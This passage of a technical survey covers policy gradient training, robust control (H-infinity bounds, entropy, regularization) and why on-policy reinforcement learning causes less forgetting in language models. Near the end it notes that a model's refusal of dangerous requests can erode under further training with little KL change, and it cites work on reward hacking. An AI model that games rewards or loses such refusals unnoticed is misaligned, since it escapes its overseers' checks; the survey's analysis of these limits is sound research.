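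The designer supplies the directions and variances of these random changes. A gain is mean-square stabilizing if the average squared state goes to zero despite them, and any other gain has infinite cost. The protection therefore comes from the cost, as in LQR. Gravell and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient and Gauss-Newton all converge to the global optimum at a linear rate, because the cost is gradient dominated everywhere in the allowed set.

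In the one-dimensional system, let the coefficient of the state vary around 1 with variance v. The average cost becomes

(1 + K²) / (1 − (1 − K)² − v).

With v = 0.6, the optimum moves from 0.618 to 0.820, where the norm is 1.58. This meets the bound of 1.6, but the optimum violates the bound when v is below about 0.55. During training, this cost keeps K between 0.368 and 1.632, and the norm at those limits is 2.90 and 5.21. So the controller could violate the bound on the way to an optimum that satisfies it.

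Mean-square stability does give a different guarantee at every step. Gravell and colleagues consider a single state that is multiplied by a plus random noise of variance v. If this system is mean-square stable, the system without noise remains stable under any constant change of a up to

√(a² + v) − |a|.

At K = 0.820, a is 0.180 and the formula guarantees a margin of 0.615. The actual margin is 0.82, so the formula is conservative. It gives a margin of zero when v = 0, because ordinary stability alone guarantees no particular margin. The result applies to constant changes in one coefficient, while the H-infinity bound also covers errors that have their own dynamics, such as an actuator that responds late.

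Too much noise leaves the problem without a solution, because no gain is mean-square stabilizing when v is 1 or more. Multiplicative noise also slows learning, because the permitted steps are shorter and, without a model, the engineer needs more and longer trial runs.

Domain randomization draws the errors once per model, not at every time step. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) shows that a large gain K can be risky in this setting because two systems whose A and B matrices each differ by at most ε have closed loops that differ by up to (1 + ‖K‖)ε. The domain randomization objective has no number that corresponds directly to γ.

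### What robustness costs in performance

Every method in the table that meets the bound has a higher average cost than LQR. For mixed design on the one-dimensional system, one can calculate the increase directly. The best gain is the positive solution of

K² + K = γ²/(γ² − 1),

which gives the following values.

| Bound γ | Best gain K | Norm | Average cost | Increase over LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
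| none | 0.618 | 1.90 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.637 | 1.86 | 1.619 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.673 | 1.79 | 1.627 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.66 | 1.673 | 3.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.875 | 1.52 | 1.794 | 10.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.932 | 1.47 | 1.877 | 16.0% |

The first improvements in robustness add little to the LQR cost because it is flat near its minimum. Tightening γ from 5 to 3 raises the cost by about half a percent, whereas going from 1.6 to 1.5 adds about five percentage points. As γ approaches √2, the lowest norm that any gain can achieve here, the total increase approaches 23.6%. The average costs agree with the γ⁻⁴ scaling that Lee and colleagues derived in 2022, since halving γ from 10 to 5 multiplies the extra cost by about 16.5. The extra cost grows faster than this close to the lowest achievable norm.

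Their analysis applies to mixed design because their controller has the same formula as the optimal mixed-design gain when disturbances enter every state directly. They derived it from a different problem, in which both random noise and an adversary with limited average power disturb the system. The engineer specifies that limit, and a binary search finds the corresponding γ. This may be easier than choosing γ directly if the engineer knows how strong the gusts or load changes are.

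Lee and colleagues also tested their controller on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight, with four states and two controls. Under zero-mean random noise, the LQR controller had the lowest cost and theirs came close. Their controller did better than LQR, a pure H-infinity controller and another version of mixed design when the mean of the noise drifted slowly, and also when an adversary chose part of the disturbance. The adversarial test used the same power limit as the design, which favors their controller, so the drifting noise is a more independent test.

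In a second example, the control changes the velocity, which changes the position through a coupling ρ. When the coupling was weak, so the control barely affected the position, the robust controller's average cost was far above LQR's. The gap shrank steadily as ρ increased from 0.3 to 1.2.

### When a regularizer is equivalent to robustness

A regularizer in the objective can sometimes have exactly the same effect as a worst-case calculation. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proved this for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of reinforcement learning, which has states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. The results cover MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and policies that assign a probability to each action.

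Suppose the true rewards in a state may lie anywhere within distance c of the assumed rewards. If π is the list of action probabilities, the worst expected reward is the expected reward under the assumed rewards minus c‖π‖, because an adversary does the most damage by lowering each reward in proportion to the probability of that action. The learner can therefore subtract c‖π‖ from the expected reward without searching for the worst case.

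For example, suppose two actions have assumed rewards of 2 and 1, with c = 2. A policy that always takes the first action could earn as little as 0. The policy with the best worst case takes that action 69% of the time and earns at least 0.18. The regularizer makes the policy more random, which limits the damage from an error in any one reward.

Errors in the transition probabilities require a second term, proportional to the size of the policy and to the size of the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. These errors matter more when future rewards are large. A regularizer that depends only on the policy, such as an entropy bonus, therefore covers uncertain rewards but not uncertain dynamics.

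The extended version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023), measured the time saved on a 5 × 5 grid. Evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with the regularizer and 54.8 seconds with a robust solver, and both gave the same values. However, among other conditions, the theory requires the radius of the transition errors to be below (1 − d)/(d√n), where n is the number of states and d is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With 100 states and d = 0.99, this limit is about 0.001.

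Mixed design has a similar structure, since the extra term in P̃_K turns an ordinary evaluation of the controller into a worst-case one. In these MDPs, though, every policy has a finite worst-case value, so an update may lead to a policy that performs badly but never to one whose worst-case value is undefined. In linear control, the worst-case cost exists only inside the robust set, which is why the choice of update matters so much there.

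### Which disturbances entropy covers

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for being random, and it often produces policies that cope with changed conditions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) examines which changes it covers. For changes in reward, the paper shows that the entropy objective exactly equals the lowest expected total reward over a set of alternative reward functions.

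The set is less natural than the word "robust" suggests. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, it contains the pairs (r₁, r₂) for which

e^(2 − r₁) + e^(1 − r₂) ≤ 1.

Both rewards in every such pair are above their original values, so the set excludes the original pair. Lowering every reward in the set by ln 2 brings the original pair back in without changing which policy is best. The shifted set covers a loss of up to about 0.69 on one action, but only if the other action's reward rises. An engineer would have to judge whether the likely errors resemble this.

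For changed dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine proved a lower bound, not an equivalence. To do well on a reward r under altered dynamics, one trains on a more pessimistic reward that uses the logarithm of r and adds the entropy of the next state. This entropy can be hard to calculate without a model, but if the noise is the same everywhere, it is constant and can be left out. The set of covered dynamics is at least as large as the entropy of the policy, so a larger entropy coefficient gives more protection.

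The experiments support this. In one task, a robot arm inserted a peg while an optimizer searched for the worst position of the hole. Policies from both ordinary and maximum-entropy training succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and neither worked for larger shifts. In a pushing task with sudden displacements, only the largest entropy coefficient gave robustness to large disturbances.

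Eysenbach and Levine note that their set differs from the one in H-infinity control and that the method may not be robust to the latter. The one-dimensional system shows that it need not be. Let the controller choose u = −Kx plus random exploration of variance s. The average cost, before subtracting the entropy bonus, is

(1 + s)(1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)) + s.

Exploration multiplies the part that depends on K by a constant, so its minimum stays at 0.618. A larger entropy coefficient makes the commands more random, but the norm of the average response remains 1.90. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires training on the pessimistic reward, and that reward is no longer quadratic.

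*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* combines an entropy bonus with multiplicative noise in the general case. If the one-dimensional system had both, the noise would change the gain and the entropy bonus would set the amount of exploration.

### Regularization against noisy data

In data-driven control, regularization usually addresses another problem, the effect of noisy data. Direct methods calculate a gain from recorded states and controls without first estimating A and B. They represent the closed loop as a combination of the recorded data, and many combinations can correspond to the same gain. If the data are noisy, the optimizer may choose a combination in which the noise makes the controller look good. A regularizer discourages this and pushes the result toward certainty equivalence, which means estimating the model and designing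 the controller as if the estimate were exact.

Implicit regularization also occurs in this field. *Data-Driven Continuous-Time LQR* (2026) restates the discrete-time result that projected gradient descent stays among the combinations the regularizer would favor if it starts among them, and proves a continuous-time counterpart for noise-free data. As in mixed design, the update preserves a property of the starting point, but here the property concerns how the controller represents the data and does not limit the H-infinity norm.

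A different parameterization can make the regularizer unnecessary. *Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the controller through the data's covariance, which stays the same size however long the recording is. The problem then has the intended solution without a regularization term, a property the paper calls self-regularized.

Explicit regularization remains useful when the data carry little information in some direction. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) adds a small constant to the diagonal of the data covariance and shows that this is equivalent to estimating the model by ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated coefficients toward zero. But the weight of a regularizer can be difficult to choose. *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024) studies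 a regularized method whose gain, if the weight stays fixed, tends to zero as a noisy recording gets longer. A zero gain means no control, so an unstable system stays unstable. The gain did not vanish in a simulation where the weight grew in proportion to the length of the recording.

Regularizing against noisy data can even make a controller less robust to model error. Suppose the recorded states and controls in the one-dimensional system are uncorrelated and equally large, and ridge regression shrinks both estimated coefficients from 1 to 0.9. The LQR gain for the estimated model is then 0.56 instead of 0.618, which gives a norm of 2.05 instead of 1.90 on the true system. With poor data, the ridge term may still be worthwhile because it prevents much larger errors. But an engineer who needs a norm below γ has to impose that bound separately.

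### Choosing and combining methods

Implicit regularization is most useful when a controller has to improve while it runs a machine, starts out robust, and needs a bound on the same output that defines its cost. The bound then holds at every step, and each update takes roughly as much computation as solving one Riccati equation. If only the final controller matters and a model is available, solving the constrained problem directly makes more sense and can give a lower average cost, as projection did in the example.

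Explicit constraints are necessary for requirements that the theorem does not cover, such as a maximum temperature or a region that a robot must not enter. A neural network policy trained in a simulator may have no usable H-infinity bound, so randomized models or an entropy bonus are practical choices. The engineer should then test the policy against the disturbances that matter.

Some explicit penalties can be added to mixed design without weakening it. An engineer can raise R to discourage large commands, as long as the starting gain is robust for the new output. The new output is never smaller than the old one, so a bound on the new norm also bounds the old. On the one-dimensional system with γ = 1.6, raising R from 1 to 1.2 moves the best gain from 0.875 to 0.903 and lowers the norm under the original R from 1.52 to 1.49. The same change would lower the gain in LQR, but here the gain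 rises because the larger output makes the bound harder to meet.

When gradients are noisy, an engineer with an approximate model can combine a tighter γ with an explicit check. If training uses γ = 1.5 while the machine requires only γ = 1.6, the exact updates keep K between 0.894 and 1.039, and an error of up to 0.04 in either direction still leaves the gain inside the set for 1.6. If the check finds that a new gain has a norm above 1.5, the engineer returns to the previous gain and estimates the step again. The tighter γ raises the best average cost from 1.79 to 1.88. The check requires computing the norm after each update, but not projecting onto the robust set.

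## Evidence beyond linear robust control

Policy gradient training can preserve or favor properties other than an H-infinity bound, even when the objective has no term for them. Researchers have found such effects in LQR with few starting states, in decision problems with finitely many states, and in language models. Most of these results describe the policy at the end of training, but a few cover every policy produced during training, as the mixed design theorem does.

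### Starting states that training did not cover

LQR theory usually assumes that the starting states in training cover every direction. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied what a controller learns when they do not. Their problem lasts H steps, control effort carries no penalty, and the controller can cancel any state in a single step. A gain minimizes the training cost if it immediately cancels every starting state used in training, however it responds to the remaining directions. Infinitely many gains do this, and which of them training selects is a question of implicit regularization in the machine-learning sense.

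Starting from K = 0, the ordinary gradient leads to a gain that depends on which states the system visits during training. Suppose a system has two state variables and swaps their values at every time step, and every training run starts with the first variable at 1 and the second at 0. Without control, the 1 moves back and forth between the variables, so each run visits both directions. The gradient weights each visited state by the number of time steps that remain. In a ten-step task, the weights total 30 for the starting direction and 25 for the other. With a step size of 1/60, one gradient step gives a gain that brings the starting state to zero in one time step. If the system instead starts in the other direction, which training never did, the same gain shrinks the state to a sixth of its size in one time step.

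Razin and colleagues proved a bound for systems in which any number D of state variables pass their values around in a circle. They compared the final trained gain with a baseline that cancels the training state and does nothing in the other directions. The trained gain's squared error in those directions is at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² times the baseline's, so it tends to zero as the task length H grows.

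If the system leaves both variables unchanged instead of swapping them, no run visits the second direction, and training never makes the gain respond to it. Razin and colleagues proved that, at every iterate, the controller applies no control to a state orthogonal to all the states it visited in training. In this example, the second variable therefore never changes, so the gain does not stabilize the system even though training reaches the lowest possible cost. The ordinary gradient had the same limitation in Case 2, where disturbances never reached part of the state.

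Most systems lie between these extremes. For randomly generated systems, Razin and colleagues proved that the first gradient step improves the response to unseen directions on average. However, with five state variables and five time steps, the guaranteed improvement is only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ relative to the baseline, even at the largest step size the theorem allows. When they simulated random systems of that size to the end of training, the improvement was substantial, though often smaller than on the circular system.

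Policy gradient does not select the smallest gain that fits the training data. Among all gains with the lowest training cost, the baseline has the smallest sum of squared entries. In the swapping example, that sum is 1, while policy gradient ends at a gain with a sum of 1.69. Gradient descent on a + b = 2 did find the smallest solution, so results from ordinary regression do not automatically apply to control.

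Razin and colleagues also trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum and to hold a simulated quadcopter at a target position. An untrained network gives commands near zero, so both machines fall early in training and pass through lower positions. After training, the networks worked almost perfectly from unseen starting points below the ones used in training. Success on the training starts did not guarantee this, since Razin and colleagues changed the training objective and produced networks that did well on those starts but failed on the unseen ones. For the quadcopter, success also depended on how far the new start was from the training starts. These tests changed the starting state but not the machine's dynamics, so they do not measure tolerance for model error.

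### High-entropy policies in finite problems

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, several actions can be equally good, and an optimal policy may choose among them in any proportion. Some training methods favor high-entropy policies, which keep this choice as random as possible, even though the objective contains no entropy bonus.

The results use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

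KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

It is zero when p and q are the same and infinite if p includes an action that q gives zero probability. The order of the two distributions matters.

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, analyzed the natural gradient with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. They proved that the policy at training time t is the one that maximizes

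reward − (1/t) · (divergence from the starting policy),

where the divergence is KL(new ‖ start), averaged over the states that the new policy visits. Training without any regularizer therefore follows the same path as a series of explicitly regularized problems whose penalty gradually weakens. In the limit, the policy reaches the optimal policy closest to the start. If training starts from a policy that chooses all actions equally often, the limit is an optimal policy that stays as random as possible in this sense.

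The theorem also shows that, by the same measure, no policy along the training path is further from the starting policy than the limit is. This resembles the guarantee for mixed design, but the property here is closeness to the starting policy, and the proof applies to continuous training time.

For example, suppose a problem has one state and three possible answers. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. The starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The natural gradient multiplies the probabilities of both correct answers by the same factor, so the first stays three times as likely as the second. The probabilities tend to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

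The ordinary gradient behaves differently. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and normalizes them. The ordinary gradient multiplies each score's change by the answer's current probability, so the first answer's score rises faster than the second's. By the time the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the first answer is about ten times as likely as the second. The ratio keeps growing, and in the limit the policy always gives the first answer. As in mixed design, the result depends on how the method rescales the gradient.

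Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, proved a related result for learning from samples. In an actor-critic method, the critic estimates how good each action is, and the actor uses those estimates to update the policy. Their method used no projection, regularizer or forced exploration, and it learned from a single run without resets. They assumed that rewards and transitions are linear in known features of states and actions. When the features just label each state, the actor's update is the natural gradient.

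Let π̄ be the optimal policy that chooses equally among all the best actions in each state, k the number of actions and d the discount factor. For a run of t policy updates with suitable settings, Hu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − t^(−1/8), every policy πᵢ in the run satisfies

KL(π̄ ‖ πᵢ) ≤ ln k + 1/(1 − d)²,

where the divergence is averaged over the states that π̄ visits.

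Of the results outside linear control, this one is closest to the control definition of implicit regularization, because every iterate stays in a fixed region without projection. The proof also uses induction. A policy in the region continues to explore the states, which keeps the critic's estimates accurate, and those estimates keep the next policy in the region.

But the region is very large. With four actions and d = 0.9, the right side is about 101. In a problem with one state and two optimal actions, a policy could choose one of them with probability 10⁻⁸⁸ and still satisfy the bound. The probability guarantee is also weak, since the permitted failure rate falls to 10% only after 10⁸ policy updates. Hu and colleagues needed the region to show that learning works without forced exploration, and any fixed bound is enough for that.

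### Flat rewards in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, researchers have linked robustness to how flat the reward is around the trained policy. A reward maximum is flat if small changes to the network's parameters barely lower the reward. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), Lee and Yoon found in 2025 that policies at flatter maxima cope better with uncertain actions, states and rewards.

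*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the part of the theory that concerns actions. The result assumes that the policy chooses a mean action and adds Gaussian noise of fixed size, and that small parameter changes can shift the mean in every direction. Each such change shifts the mean action by roughly the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, times the change. If the reward is robust to every parameter change up to a certain size, it is also robust to the action errors that those changes can produce. This result is local and covers only the final policy, not the earlier policies in training.

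Flatness also differs from an H-infinity bound. In the one-dimensional system, the LQR optimum is fairly flat, because moving K by 0.1 in either direction raises the average cost by only about 2%. But its H-infinity norm is 1.90, which violates a bound of 1.6. Flatness means that the controller tolerates small errors in its own gain, while the H-infinity bound also covers model errors that have their own dynamics.

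Much of this work seeks flatness explicitly. *Flat-RLVR* applies sharpness-aware minimization to language models. It computes each gradient at a nearby point where the objective is worse, which steers training away from sharp maxima. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* regularizes the size of the gradient. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links maximum-entropy training to flat minima and robustness, and cites earlier work in which an entropy bonus smoothed the objective and removed some local optima. Flatness is more of a by-product here, but the entropy bonus is still an explicit term. These three papers therefore support the idea that flatness helps, but they do not establish that an unmodified policy gradient method finds flat maxima.

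### Language models that stay close to their starting point

Developers often train an existing language model on a new task, and the model may then lose skills it already had. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. Another, on-policy reinforcement learning, has the model generate its own answers and makes those with high rewards more likely.

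In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

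Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing scores on the old benchmarks, whereas supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but clearly lowered scores elsewhere, most sharply in mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of this forgetting was KL(start ‖ trained), measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification problem and 71% in the language models. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained only 34% to 58% in the image-classification problem.

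The proposed mechanism, called RL's Razor, is that on-policy training is biased toward solutions to a new task that are close to the original model. The three-answer problem shows why this might happen. The table lists the final policy for each training method and its divergence from the starting policy, KL(trained ‖ start).

| Training | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer | Divergence from start |
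|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Fit the starting policy's own correct answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Natural gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Supervised training on answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Supervised training moves the policy to the answers in its examples, which may be ones the model rarely gave. On-policy training can only reinforce answers the model already produces. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that discarding a model's wrong answers and keeping the correct ones in their original proportions gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original, which in this example has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

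They extended this to a theorem about the limit of training. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a convex family of policies, policy gradient converges under certain regularity conditions to the optimal policy closest to the start, as measured by KL(trained ‖ start). The argument treats training as alternating between two projections, one onto the distributions that contain only correct answers and one back onto the policies the model can represent. The theorem cannot apply to every policy gradient method, because the ordinary softmax gradient in the table ends further from the start. It also covers only the final policy, and the best predictor of forgetting in the experiments was the reverse divergence, KL(start ‖ trained). The policies of a large neural network do not generally form a convex family, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem for language models.

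Shenfeld and colleagues tested the explanation in two further experiments. On the image task, they calculated the correct labeling closest to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage is not specific to reinforcement learning. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods that differed in whether the model generated its own answers and whether training also used wrong answers. The two on-policy methods, in which the model generated its own answers, kept it closer to the starting model and preserved more old skills. Including wrong answers made little difference.

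They also tested a claim that reinforcement learning preserves skills because it changes only a few weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from the low-precision number format, which rounded small changes away. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

Other results support the difference in forgetting between the two methods more clearly than the explanation for it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, also found that GRPO moved models less and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on a sequence of tasks and found little forgetting with on-policy reinforcement learning. Replacing it with supervised fine-tuning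 caused heavy forgetting. Removing any one of the recipe's other ingredients also brought the forgetting back, so on-policy learning was not sufficient by itself.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, examined the internals of the same Qwen model after training on science questions. They identified the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that the starting model relied on for this task. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of these heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. It also retained more old skills, even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's. This conflicts with the idea that a small divergence explains the retention.

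Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not directly refute Shenfeld and colleagues, because they measured divergence on the old tasks, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. The training also differed, since Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and so compared one stage of training with two. They studied only one model, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the relationship they found holds for the largest models.

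### When further training erodes earlier skills

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning can forget heavily too. They trained models that process images and text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. After each stage, they tested the model on the earlier tasks. With standard reinforcement learning, performance on those tasks dropped sharply. The model had learned the weakened skills in earlier stages and still had them when the next stage began.

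Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests made forgetting look milder than it is. One study used datasets published two to seven years before the model, so the model may have seen similar material in its original training and retained the skills more easily. Another study's conclusions rest on a single jigsaw task. Luo and colleagues therefore chose datasets published in 2025 on which the starting model did poorly. *Simple Recipe Works* notes that most earlier research on continual reinforcement learning found significant forgetting when training simply moved from one task to the next, so its own good results are an exception that needs explaining.

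A common safeguard against forgetting is to penalize KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, the penalty built into GRPO did not reduce forgetting, and it made new tasks harder to learn. They attribute this to measuring the divergence on prompts from the current task, since a model can stay close to its old behavior on those prompts and still change on others.

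They proved a bound that uses the old task instead. If rewards on that task vary by at most B and answers have at most H tokens (the units of text that a model produces one at a time), then

change in average reward ≤ B · √(H · κ/2),

where κ is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token, measured on old prompts along answers that the old model would give. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 500 tokens, κ has to stay below 0.00004 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1. The bound applies to any new policy, including intermediate ones, but evaluating it requires the old prompts, which developers may no longer have.

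Luo and colleagues therefore developed a substitute that needs no old data. After each task, it marks the parameters that moved most and penalizes further changes to them. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, the old behavior tends to be most sensitive to these parameters. The method reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested. The penalty is explicit regularization, which they added because the implicit preference for nearby solutions was not enough.

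Erosion can also happen within a single task. In the three-answer problem, the ordinary gradient gradually eliminates a correct answer that the starting policy gave 20% of the time, while the average reward rises. Researchers call a similar narrowing in language models distribution sharpening, and *Flat-RLVR* explicitly searches for flatness to counter it.

### What the linear proof had that these settings lack

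The proof of the mixed design theorem relies on the cost matrix P_K, which certifies the current gain and determines a region of safe gains around the next step. The theorem does not follow from a general tendency of policy gradients to make conservative changes to a controller. A neural network policy usually has no such certificate. Developers can test a new language model on benchmarks, but only after the update, and a finite set of tests may miss a change that matters. The bound by Luo and colleagues comes closer to a certificate, but it limits only the average loss on a known task and does not guarantee in advance that an update will satisfy it.

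The linear theory also defines exactly what training must preserve: the gain must stay in the robust set, which limits the worst case. A language model's "earlier skills" have no comparable definition, and KL divergence is a poor substitute because it averages over prompts. Suppose a model declines one kind of dangerous request 99% of the time, and such requests make up one prompt in 10,000. If further training reduces that rate to 1%, the average KL(start ‖ trained) may rise by as little as 0.00045. If the new task contains no such requests, the divergence measured on its prompts will not reflect the change at all.

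Finally, the theorem's guarantee holds only if the starting gain is robust, which an engineer can verify by solving a Riccati equation. Nobody can verify a large neural network this way. Even if on-policy training reliably kept a language model close to its starting point, it would preserve the starting model's faults along with its skills. The linear theory can still cover a nonlinear machine that stays close enough to a linear model, but language models have no obvious equivalent.
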